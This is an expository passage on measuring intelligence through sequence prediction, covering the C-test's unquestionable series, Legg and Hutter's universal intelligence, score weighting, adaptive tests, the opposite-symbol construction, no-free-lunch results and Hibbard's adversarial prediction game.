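The C-test allows only patterns that explain every symbol in the series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call such patterns "projectible". For example, "repeat a, b" is not projectible for a, b, a, b, a, c, a, b, because it does not explain the c.

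The third published item shows why this matters. It can also be read as a repeating cycle of moves (down two letters, up one, stay, up two). Starting from c, this cycle gives c, a, b, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, d, f. The printed series is the same except that it lacks the second b. A person who sees the cycle might take the missing letter for a misprint and still answer d, the published answer. But the next letter after that would be f under the cycle and another d under the rule with growing groups.

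If a test allowed exceptions, an examinee could defend almost any answer by treating letters that didn't fit as exceptions. But forbidding exceptions also excludes noisy sequences, in which a good examinee has to find a rule that holds only most of the time.

### Rejecting series with rival continuations

Even a pattern without exceptions can have a rival. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a, b, b, c, c. Two short rules fit these five letters:

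| Rule | First nine letters |
|---|---|
| Print the nth letter of the alphabet n times | a, b, b, c, c, **c**, d, d, d |
| Print a once, then every later letter twice | a, b, b, c, c, **d**, d, e, e |

The first rule gives c as the sixth letter and the second gives d. Their programs have similar lengths in the C-test's language, so an examinee could defend either answer, and the test rejects the series. Including the sixth letter in the opening would solve the problem by ruling out one of the rules.

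A series that passes this check is called unquestionable. In Hernández-Orallo's later formal definition, p* is the least complex program for the series. The series is unquestionable after L terms if every program that reproduces those terms and is at most δ bits more complex than p* gives the same continuation as p*.

The size of δ matters because every rule has an alternative that matches it on all the visible terms and then differs. For example, "every third letter, but q at the fifth place" fits a, d, g, j. If δ were large enough to include such rules, no series would pass. Hernández-Orallo therefore sets δ to the complexity of the simplest clause that adds an exception.

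The definition requires agreement only on the continuation, so the rules behind it can differ. For example, the C-test accepts the series a, b, c, a as an easy item with the answer b. "Repeat a, b, c" gives this answer, but so does a rule that prints a, b, c, then a, b, c, d, then a, b, c, d, e. The two rules first differ at the seventh letter, where the first gives a and the second gives d, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the examiner asks only for the fifth letter.

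Whether a series is unquestionable depends on the language. The toy language has no way to count, so it has no general program for "the nth letter n times". It can print the other series in the table, which continues a, b, b, c, c with d, in four instructions: print X, X forward, print X, jump. The shortest toy program that continues with c has seven instructions and is nine bits longer. With a margin of five bits, a series that the C-test rejects would count as unquestionable in the toy language.

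Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the restrictions on patterns and series were meant to make the test less subjective, in both the choice of reference machine and the choice between rival patterns. They think the restrictions reduced both problems but didn't completely solve them. Some newer tests don't check for rival continuations. Hernández-Orallo criticises SuperARC, a 2026 test that also uses sequences of increasing complexity, for allowing them.

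### Why harder rules need longer openings

The three published items show 4, 7 and 10 letters before the examinee has to answer. One reason for the increase is that a more complicated rule needs a longer sequence before stating the rule is shorter than listing the letters.

A program can always print the visible letters one by one and then add any letter at all. Naming one of 26 letters takes about 4.7 bits, so such a program grows by about that much with every new letter. A program for a real rule stays the same length. Hernández-Orallo shows that an item can be unquestionable only if its rule costs at least δ bits less than the listing. If the listing needs β bits per term and c₀ bits for the instructions around them, then a rule of c bits needs an opening of at least

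L = (c + δ − c₀) / β

terms. With β = 4.7, δ = 10 and c₀ = 5, a 20-bit rule needs at least six letters and a 40-bit rule at least ten.

A rule with exceptions falls between these two cases. Specifying where each exception occurs in a series of length L takes about log₂ L bits. If the true series keeps departing from a simple rule, the description of that rule and its exceptions grows with every departure and eventually becomes too long to compete.

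Listing is only one kind of rival, so the formula gives a minimum. In the toy language, we can work out the best rival of every kind. The table compares the length of the program for the intended rule with that of the shortest program that fits the same letters but continues differently. A positive number means the intended rule's program is shorter by that many bits.

| Letters shown | a, d, g, j | a, a, z, c, y, e, x |
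|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −12 |
| 3 | 15 | −6 |
| 4 | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | | 6 |
| 6 | | 18 |
| 7 | | 21 |

After a, d, the program that prints a, d, d, g, g, j is a close rival to the intended rule. The third letter rules out that program, and the intended rule's lead jumps to 15 bits.

The interleaved series takes longer because each new letter belongs to only one of its two halves. After a, a, z, two programs with four instructions fit, and both are shorter than the true one. One prints z next and the other prints a. After five letters (a, a, z, c, y), a program only six bits longer than the true one still fits, and it prints x next. With a margin of ten bits, the first series becomes unquestionable after three letters and the interleaved one after six.

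Longer openings also put more load on memory and attention, so an examinee may do worse on harder items because there are more letters to keep track of, not only because the rule is harder to find.

### The trial on people

The makers of the C-test gave it to people together with a conventional IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2014, 2015) reports, as preliminary results, that people did worse on items with a higher calculated difficulty and that those who did well on the C-test also tended to do well on the IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call the correlation with IQ high but give no coefficient.

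The first correlation is more informative because the ratings predicted which items people would find hard without using any data about people. But the evidence is limited, because the published plot covers only eight levels of difficulty, from 7 to 14.

The correlation with IQ is less surprising because many IQ tests contain letter or number series. Two tests with similar questions would probably correlate even if both measured only skill at such questions.

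Both papers say that success "seems to be very small from difficulty 8 on", but the sequence a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and most adults can continue it easily. If nearly everyone had failed from level 8 upwards, seven of the eight levels in the plot would have barely distinguished between people, and a high correlation with IQ would be hard to explain. The 8 may be an error, or the plot may use a different scale from the printed items. Until someone resolves the mismatch, the trial supports the claim that success falls as difficulty rises, but not any particular success rate at a given level.

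### One answer per series

Like the sequence questions in IQ tests, the C-test asks for one continuation of each series, so it measures completion rather than speed of learning. The proposed version for examinees without language would give feedback after each guess, which would let them learn the task from experience. It would still measure completion, because each exercise is a whole series with one answer, and the feedback would come too late to help the examinee find that series' rule. According to Hernández-Orallo's 2015 paper, the early proposals for extending the C-test were never fully developed.

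To measure learning speed, the examiner would have to reveal each series letter by letter and check for rivals at every position that counts towards the score. The existing check would no longer be enough. For example, the series a, b, c, a has a defensible fifth letter, but a new disagreement appears at the seventh.

Some early mistakes are also unavoidable, and a reference predictor can be used to identify them. One such predictor always follows the shortest toy program that fits the letters so far. Its guess at the first letter is ignored, because it has no evidence yet. On a, d, g, j it predicts a second a, gets d, and makes no more mistakes. On the interleaved series it is wrong at the third letter, where it predicts another a, and at the fourth, where it predicts a or z. It is right from the fifth letter on. An examinee who misses the same two letters has learned the series as fast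 as this predictor, while one who still makes mistakes at the tenth letter has learned it more slowly.

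## Combining results on many sequences into one score

An examiner combining results on many sequences into one score has to decide how much weight to give each result. The weights can change the ranking when one examinee does better on simple sequences and another on complicated ones. All possible sequences can't have equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. The examiner can instead give simpler sequences more weight, or group the sequences by difficulty and choose a weight for each group.

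### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, weight tasks by simplicity in a definition of intelligence that covers far more than sequences. Their tasks are environments, which are programs that exchange signals with the examinee. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the examinee responds with an action. The rewards from one environment can add up to at most 1. The universal intelligence of an examinee π is

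Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ of this kind, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in it. The weights are those of the universal distribution.

An agent that does well only in one complex environment scores badly. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It plays chess extremely well, but chess has a tiny weight in the score because it is a complex environment, and Deep Blue can't exploit even the simplest patterns elsewhere.

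Predicting a sequence is the special case in which the examinee's actions affect the rewards but not the observations. As Halmes sets it out, the observation is the latest symbol, the action is a guess at the next one, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. Discounting keeps the total from exceeding 1 if the discount weights w₁, w₂, w₃, ... add up to 1. The formula becomes

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(x)) · (w₁·hit₁ + w₂·hit₂ + w₃·hit₃ + ...)

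where the sum runs over all computable sequences x, and hitₜ is 1 if π guesses symbol t of x correctly and 0 otherwise.

Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that examinees who prefer the simplest explanation do well on average, even if they sometimes fail. They describe a game in which a questioner holds twenty $10 notes, asks "Yes or No?" for each one, and hands it over if the player says yes. After a dozen rounds an intelligent player will say yes every time, but does not know that the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. But this game has less weight in the sum than the same game without the shooting, because its program needs extra instructions for the 13th round. If those instructions take ten bits, the game has about a thousandth of the weight, so saying yes is still the better strategy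 on average.

Universal intelligence is a definition rather than a usable test, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest that an examiner might approximate it by going through the programs from the shortest up, since short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. The examiner would have to reset the examinee's memory along the way to keep the examinee from learning the order of the programs.

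### The C-test's scoring formula

The C-test has N series at each difficulty h from 1 to a maximum H. Let r(h) be the fraction of the N series that the examinee continues correctly. Hernández-Orallo gives the total score as

I = 1ᵉ·r(1) + 2ᵉ·r(2) + ... + Hᵉ·r(H)

The examiner chooses the exponent e. With e = 0, every difficulty counts the same. With e = 1, difficulty 10 counts ten times as much as difficulty 1. A negative e gives easier series more weight.

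Hernández-Orallo argues that hard items should count at least as much as easy ones. If all difficulties count equally, an examinee who solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as one who solves everything up to difficulty 10. If items of difficulty h have weight 2^(−h) instead, the two scores would differ by less than 0.001.

### An example in which the weights decide the ranking

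Suppose a test stops at difficulty 10. Examinee A solves everything at difficulties 1 to 5 and nothing beyond. Examinee B fails at difficulties 1 and 2 but solves everything from 3 to 10.

| Weight of difficulty h | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−h) | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 1 (e = 0) | 5 | 8 |
| h (e = 1) | 15 | 52 |

With weights of 2^(−h), the weights for difficulties 1 and 2 total 0.75, and those for difficulties 6 to 10 total only 0.03. B could never catch up, even on a test without a maximum difficulty, because the weights from difficulty 3 upwards add up to 0.25. With the C-test's formula, B stays ahead unless e is below about −0.53.

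The maximum difficulty can also change how two agents compare. With equal weights, A beats B by 5 to 3 on a test that stops at difficulty 5, but they tie on one that stops at 7.

### How the coding of programs changes the weights

The comparison assumes one item at each difficulty. The universal distribution weights each item separately, so a difficulty with many items gets a larger total weight. If n(h) items have a complexity of h bits, their combined weight is n(h) · 2^(−h).

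Hernández-Orallo shows that n(h) depends on how the reference machine recognises the end of a program. A very inefficient code writes each program as a string of 1s followed by a 0. It has only one program of each length, so the weights halve from one difficulty to the next, as in the example.

A more efficient code uses characters of a fixed number of bits and reserves one character as an end marker. With four-bit characters, this leaves 15 of the 16 for instructions. Adding a character to the program length gives 15 times as many programs, each with a sixteenth of the weight, so their total weight falls by only a sixteenth.

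The next table repeats the comparison between A and B for characters of different sizes. It measures difficulty in characters instead of bits and assumes that every program produces a different item.

| Bits per character | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

B overtakes A at three bits per character, although each extra bit still halves an item's weight. With 12-bit characters, the totals are almost equal over a wide range of difficulties. They must still fall eventually, because otherwise their sum would be infinite.

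On a real machine the effect would probably be smaller, since many long programs print nothing or print the same sequence as a shorter program. Machines differ in which sequences they make simple, and this can change the ranking too.

### Characteristic curves

A characteristic curve avoids the choice of weights by showing the success rate at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls it an agent response curve and adapts it from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. Psychometricians usually draw a curve for each test question, showing how likely people of different abilities are to answer it correctly. An agent response curve instead shows how one agent performs on questions of different difficulties.

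The C-test's score with e = 0 is essentially the area under this curve. Very different curves can have the same area. An examinee who solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing from 6 to 10 scores 5, and so does one who solves half the items at each of the ten difficulties. The first would be a better choice for a job that consists of easy problems, and the second for a job where occasionally solving a hard problem is valuable.

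The curves also show which items are worth using. If every examinee passes nearly all the items at a certain difficulty, or nearly none, more items of that difficulty won't help tell the examinees apart.

The area under a curve that never reaches zero could be infinite. Hernández-Orallo proves that this can't happen if an item's difficulty is the length of the shortest program that does acceptably well on it. For example, an examinee that is itself an 80-bit program can't do acceptably well on an item of difficulty 81, because the examinee would then be an 80-bit solution and the item's difficulty would be at most 80.

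This limit has little practical use for large programs. A language model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has a limit of at least 16 billion bits, far above the difficulty of any test item. If difficulty also includes running time, as in the C-test, the limit exists only when the examinee has a fixed number of steps. Hernández-Orallo suggests that examiners stop at a maximum difficulty, such as 200 bits.

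### Why success need not fall steadily with difficulty

Real curves can also rise in places, as examinee B's does. One reason is that the difficulty of a sequence depends on its program, while examinees differ in what they know. Someone who has memorised the digits of π can continue 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 at once, although a program that computes π is longer than the programs for many series that would puzzle the same person.

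Halmes notes that a very intelligent examinee might do worse than others on very easy problems, for example by looking for a more complicated rule than the item has.

The way the examiner scores a single sequence can have a similar effect. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that gives the same output in every round except those whose number is a power of 2, where a complicated formula determines the output. Such a sequence can be highly complex, but only ten of the first 1,000 rounds have a number that is a power of 2, so an examinee who always guesses the usual symbol makes at most ten mistakes in those rounds. This examinee gets a higher share of guesses right than it would on many simpler sequences, even though it never learns the formula and may keep making mistakes forever.

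Finally, some bumps are due to chance. If an examinee has a 50 per cent chance of solving each item, its success rate on ten items will typically differ from 50 per cent by about 16 percentage points. A dip or peak at one difficulty therefore means little unless the test has many items of that difficulty.

### The weight of trivial items

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that the universal intelligence measure depends almost entirely on trivial tasks. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. A highly intelligent agent that was careless on simple tasks would therefore get a low score.

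The share of the weight on the four lowest difficulties depends on the coding. It is 94 per cent with one item per difficulty, but only 23 per cent with four-bit characters.

When the share is high, the score has two practical weaknesses. If all examinees pass the four lowest difficulties, their scores all lie between 0.94 and 1, however much they differ on harder items. A single mistake at difficulty 1 also lowers the score by 0.5, which is more than the items from difficulty 2 to 10 are worth together.

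Sampling items at random from the universal distribution doesn't solve the problem, because the examiner will keep drawing the same few simple ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that if the examiner rejects repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list of items in order of complexity.

Legg and Hutter use the weights because they think a test should reward a preference for simple explanations. The C-test rewards this preference by using only unquestionable items instead, so the answer that follows from the simplest rule is correct at every difficulty. The examiner can therefore weight all difficulties equally and still reward simplicity.

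### A minimum difficulty or the highest difficulty passed

One remedy is to leave out the easiest items. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe attribute this idea to Bill Hibbard, who proposed using only environments above a minimum complexity. In the example, B leads 0.25 to 0.22 when the test starts at difficulty 3, even with weights of 2^(−h).

If the examiner sets a minimum difficulty, the weights still halve at each step, so the four lowest remaining difficulties again carry almost 94 per cent of the total. The minimum only moves the problem to slightly harder items unless the examiner also changes the weights. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that it isn't clear how to choose the minimum, and that a test without simple items can't measure weak examinees.

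Another remedy, which Halmes mentions, is to report the highest difficulty at which the examinee does significantly better than chance. By this measure, A scores 5 and B scores 10. The method needs no weights, but it is sensitive to luck. If an examiner checks 20 difficulties and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm at each, someone who guesses at random has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one.

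Fitting a smooth curve to all the results reduces this risk. Hernández-Orallo does this in C-test ONE, the 2026 successor to the C-test. The new test measures difficulty in bits with the help of a language model. An S-shaped curve is fitted to the results of each of the twelve language models tested. The curve falls from 1 towards 0 as difficulty rises, and the model's ability is the difficulty at which the curve crosses 0.5. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the curve falls to two-thirds at 129 bits and to one-third at 190, so its ability is about 160 bits.

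A curve of this shape can't rise again once it falls, so it smooths over failures on easy items. Two models with the same ability may differ in how often they fail on such items.

### Tests that adapt to the examinee

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose a test that adjusts the difficulty after each item based on the examinee's results, so the examiner doesn't have to choose between simple and complex items in advance. Adaptive tests for people work similarly, but they need data from earlier test-takers to rate the questions, while the ratings in this test come from theory.

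The proposal covers environments in general. For sequences of 0s and 1s, a correct guess can earn 1 and a wrong guess −1, so that random guessing earns 0 on average. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start at level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused item whose difficulty is at most the current level and no more than 1 below it. If there are none left, raise the level by 1 and look again.
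3. Let the examinee guess until the time runs out, and calculate the average reward r.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + r/2 and the time limit by 1.5.
5. Go back to step 2. Whenever the test stops, the score is the average of r over all the items.

A perfect result raises the level by half. The time limit starts very low because the examiner may know nothing about the examinee's speed. It reaches about one second after 34 items, which take two seconds in total. People can't respond to most of these items in time and score 0 on them, so a short test gives them a low score.

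The level changes in proportion to the reward, which prevents a form of cheating. If every negative reward lowered the level by the same amount, an examinee could alternate between a reward of nearly 1 and a reward just below 0, averaging about 0.5 while staying on easy items.

Suppose a fast program solves every sequence up to difficulty 20 and guesses at random on harder ones. It solves the first eight items as the level rises from 1 to 17.1. The level then rises to 25.6 and stays roughly there, because random guesses score about 0. After nine items, the examiner has good evidence that the program's limit lies between 17 and 26. A fixed test that started at difficulty 1 and gave ten items at each difficulty would still be at difficulty 1.

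The final score, which is the average reward, is less informative. A second program with a limit of 100 would solve twelve items and stay near level 130. The two programs would score 0.20 and 0.30 after 40 items, but 0.02 and 0.03 after 400. The score depends heavily on when the test stops, and it barely reflects the fivefold difference between the limits. The level reached would be a better score for such programs, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat it only as additional information.

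Dips in the characteristic curve are also a problem. An examinee who can solve items at difficulty 40 but not around 25 may get stuck near level 25.6, where there can be millions of unused items. B would get past its failures at difficulties 1 and 2 because the few items at those levels soon run out.

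## Why no agent can learn every sequence

No computer program can learn every sequence. For every program that predicts sequences, another program generates a sequence on which the predictor is wrong at every symbol. This makes the choice of weights much more important, because an examinee that could learn every sequence would do well under any weighting.

### The opposite-symbol construction

Take any computable predictor that guesses 0 or 1 after every possible beginning. Legg builds the sequence that defeats it as follows:

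1. Run the predictor before any symbol has appeared, and make the first symbol the opposite of its guess.
2. Run the predictor on the first symbol, and make the second symbol the opposite of its new guess.
3. Continue in the same way, each time running the predictor on all the symbols so far.

The predictor gets every symbol wrong, so it never achieves next-value success. The sequence is computable because the predictor always outputs a prediction and a program can swap 0 and 1.

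These sequences can look quite ordinary:

| Predictor | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1111111111... |
| Guess the more common symbol so far, or 0 if there is a tie | 1010101010... |
| Guess 1 for the first six symbols, then repeat what came three symbols earlier | 000000111000111... |

The sequence is also hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor's program and fixed instructions for running it and swapping the symbols it predicts. If those instructions take c bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the predictor p. With c = 50, a 500-bit predictor fails on a sequence whose complexity is at most 550 bits.

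The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents it as a conflict between requiring a universal method to eventually detect every computable pattern and requiring the method itself to be computable. Solomonoff induction avoids the construction only because it is not computable.

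A predictor that gives probabilities does little better. The generating program can estimate those probabilities and output the symbol that appears less likely, and a rough estimate is enough. In a version from *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), the program estimates the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 1/8. It outputs 1 if the estimate is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct symbol a probability above 5/8, so it loses at least 0.678 bits per symbol in log loss. After 1,000 symbols it has lost at least 678 bits, while a different predictor with the rule built in would have lost none on the same sequence.

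An agent that tosses a real coin for each guess avoids constant failure, because no program can predict the tosses. But it is right half the time on average on every sequence, including the simplest, so it never learns.

### Better predictors but no best one

The sequence that defeats one predictor is easy for another, which can run the generating program. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows how to combine two predictors into one that learns everything either of them learns. The combined predictor starts by following the first and switches to the other after every mistake. If one of the two eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, the combined predictor does too, because any mistake after that point switches it to the predictor that has stopped making them, and it never switches again.

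The combined predictor is also a program, so it has its own opposite-symbol sequence. Someone can extend it again, but the process never ends. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

Belot also compares how many sequences a predictor learns with how many it doesn't. Once a predictor stops making mistakes, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence. It can therefore learn at most one sequence for each finite beginning after which its mistakes stop. All the finite beginnings can be put in a single list, but there are too many infinite binary sequences to list, so a predictor fails to learn almost all of them.

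This count has little bearing on tests, because most of these sequences can't be generated by any program. Among computable sequences, both the successes and the failures are countably infinite. Belot uses a finer, topological comparison to argue that failures are still far more common.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

An examiner may be interested only in sequences up to a certain complexity. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits.

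The proof uses the opposite-symbol sequence. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, because p doesn't learn it. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, so

K(p) > n − c.

With c = 50, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits must have more than 950 bits.

Legg also shows that about n bits are enough. Some programs of up to n bits keep printing symbols forever, while others stop or get stuck. Let h be the number that print forever. The predictor has the value of h built in, and after seeing k symbols it makes its next guess as follows:

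1. Run all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols.
2. Discard the programs whose first k symbols don't match the sequence.
3. Guess the next symbol printed by the first remaining program in a fixed order. If no program remains, guess 0.

Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs can print k + 1 symbols, and any two that generate different sequences have already differed in at least one symbol. From then on, the predictor is always right on any sequence of complexity at most n.

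There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write down. Marking where h ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits. For n = 100, the total is about 114 bits, plus the fixed instructions.

No general method can compute h, because of the halting problem. If the value is too high, the predictor will eventually wait forever for programs that never print enough symbols, and if it is too low, the predictor may leave out a slow program that generates the sequence. Legg's proof therefore shows that a suitable predictor exists without giving a practical way to build one.

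The lower bound applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as those that repeat a long random block.

### The role of computing time

For every n, Legg also constructs a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. Each symbol is the opposite of the one guessed by whichever of these short predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far, so a predictor with the lowest total gains a mistake at every step. Because there are finitely many of these predictors, the lowest total eventually passes any fixed number, which means that none of them ever stops making mistakes.

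Such sequences take a very long time to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits to predict the next symbol. The sequence made by always choosing the opposite of its prediction isn't a counterexample, because computing the next symbol by running the predictor takes about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps, far over the limit.

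In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Hibbard compares this limit of 2ⁿ steps with an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. The limit passes that number at about n = 400, so Legg's short predictor can, in principle, learn any sequence that anything in the universe could generate. Nobody could run this predictor in practice, and Hibbard leaves open whether an efficient one could do the same.

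Efficient predictors still have opposite-symbol sequences, and generating each new symbol requires only running the predictor once and swapping its prediction for the opposite symbol. An examiner who has a copy of a fast program, and slightly more computing power than the program uses, can therefore produce a sequence that the program always predicts incorrectly.

Restricting the set of rival predictors allows a different kind of guarantee. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers predictors whose programs fix the number of rounds of every loop before it starts. These programs always finish, and a computer can list them all. Leshem combines them into one computable predictor. On every binary sequence, its expected share of mistakes in the long run is no higher than that of any predictor on the list.

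The combined predictor can't itself be on the list. Leshem even constructs a computable sequence on which every listed predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while the error rate of a version of the combined predictor falls towards zero.

### Gödel incompleteness

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg derives a similar limit for predictors. For any such system that proves only true statements, there is a number m such that, for every n greater than m, the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many predictors do.

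To see why, suppose a program goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, then prints that predictor. If the rules of the formal system and the search instructions take 1,000 bits and n is a million, specifying n adds only about 30 bits. The whole program is then about 1,030 bits long, and the predictor it prints has at most that complexity. But a predictor that learns all those sequences must have a complexity of nearly a million bits, so the search can never find such a proof.

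Legg estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. For any complexity above m, an examiner can't prove mathematically that an examinee will learn every sequence up to that complexity, even with full access to its program.

This matters little for running a test. The examiner can still generate sequences, mark the guesses and compare examinees. Researchers can also still prove that a predictor learns a narrower family, such as all repeating blocks or all sequences within Legg's limit of 2ⁿ steps. The theorem doesn't prevent someone from building a very powerful predictor by trial and error either. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which gives researchers more reason to test them.

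### The no-free-lunch result

An examiner might try to avoid favouring anyone by using every sequence of a given length exactly once. Every predictor then makes the same number of mistakes. There are eight binary sequences of length 3, which require 24 guesses. The table shows the mistakes of three predictors, all of which start by guessing 0:

| Sequence | Always guess 0 | Repeat the last symbol | Guess the opposite of the last symbol |
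|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Any other predictor would also make 12 mistakes. The sequences 010 and 011, for example, have the same first two symbols, so a predictor makes the same third guess for both and is right for exactly one. Sequences can be paired this way at every position and for every length.

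Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, work through the same case and find that even the spread of results is the same for every predictor. Each of the 128 possible predictors makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last one.

Using a different score doesn't help if the score depends only on which guesses were right. For a given predictor, each possible record of right and wrong guesses comes from exactly one sequence. The average discounted reward and the average position of the last mistake, taken over all sequences, are therefore also the same for every predictor.

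Log loss does rank predictors, but the ranking isn't useful because the best predictor is the one that never learns from what it has seen. That predictor always gives each symbol a probability of one half and loses 3 bits on each sequence. One that puts a probability of 0.9 on each guess loses about 5.2 bits on average.

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published influential versions of the result for machine learning in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because even after a thousand 0s, as many of the remaining sequences continue with 1 as with 0. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly argue that the result ignores the structure that people and scientists successfully rely on all the time.

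Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers a particular algorithm has to justify using unequal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that equal weights need a justification too, and that Wolpert doesn't provide one. They instead defend the weaker claim that every learning algorithm that uses only data fails in some situation where another succeeds. The opposite-symbol construction already proves this for sequences, without averaging.

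A test designer has to choose the sequences, but doesn't have to decide which weights describe nature. Suppose a test contains only 000 and 111. The predictor that repeats the last symbol makes one mistake, the one that always guesses 0 makes three, and the one that guesses the opposite of the last symbol makes five. On a test with only 010 and 101, the same predictors make five, three and one, so the ranking is reversed. A test can rank predictors by mistakes only if it favours some sequences, and the choice of sequences can determine which predictor comes first.

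The problem also affects tests in which the agent's actions earn rewards. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) considers environments that have a finite number of internal states and never repeat a state during a run. If all such environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future.

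### Sequences chosen by an opponent

An examiner can let an opponent produce the sequences during the test instead of choosing them in advance. In adversarial sequence prediction, which Hibbard proposed in 2008, a predictor plays against an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time, then see what the other chose. The predictor wins if the symbols match, and otherwise the evader wins. Game theorists call this game matching pennies.

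An evader that ignores the predictor's guesses produces an ordinary sequence, so the game includes the usual test as a special case. At the other extreme, an evader that contains a copy of the predictor's program can use the opposite-symbol construction to win every round.

Hibbard proves that a large enough advantage in computing power lets either player eventually win every round. For any computable limit on running time, some predictor does this against every evader within the limit. It runs more and more possible evader programs on the history of the game and uses the first one that matches the evader's past moves to predict the next. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) shows that, for a similar predictor, each wrong program causes at most one wrong prediction. Hibbard then swaps the predictor's output symbols to get an evader that does the same against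 every predictor within the limit.

These players need unrealistic amounts of computing power, so Hibbard also ran simulations with simple programs that learned their opponent's behaviour by storing past play in a table. The size of the table represented a player's computing resources, and it grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Both players normally started with tables of the same size. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually gained all the resources and kept them. When the players made random choices more often, neither side could keep all the resources.

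Hibbard interprets the results as evidence that an arms race would also be unstable at realistic levels of computing power. But the rules of the simulation contribute to the instability, because every win makes the next one easier. An experiment with fixed tables of different sizes would test more directly how much extra resources help.

The game measures how well an examinee can find the pattern in an opponent's play while the opponent responds to the examinee's guesses. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that this is only one skill, and that the game is useless for players with a source of true randomness, since anyone who tosses a coin will win about half the rounds against any opponent.

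The result also depends on the opponents. The next table shows the share of rounds that two simple predictors win in the long run against three evaders. Both predictors start by guessing 0, and all three evaders start with 0.

| Evader | Predictor that always guesses 0 | Predictor that repeats the evader's last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays 0 | all | all |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 | half | none |
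| Plays the opposite of the predictor's last guess | none | half |

The two predictors tie against the first evader, and each beats the other against one of the remaining two. Choosing evaders therefore raises the same problem as choosing sequences. Matches against the third evader are also harder to compare, because the first predictor is tested on 0111... and the second on 01100110....

In 2011 Hibbard proposed a measure that doesn't require choosing individual evaders. It sorts evaders into levels by running time, and a predictor's score is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader. The measure uses no weights, so very hard evaders don't count for less than easy ones.

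The levels still depend on the choice and order of the functions that set the time limits. Hibbard took these functions from a published list, and each level uses the largest values reached by the functions listed so far. Moving a fast-growing function to the front of the list would change the levels and could change the scores. Alexander and Hibbard call this way of grading evaders somewhat arbitrary and describe several alternatives.

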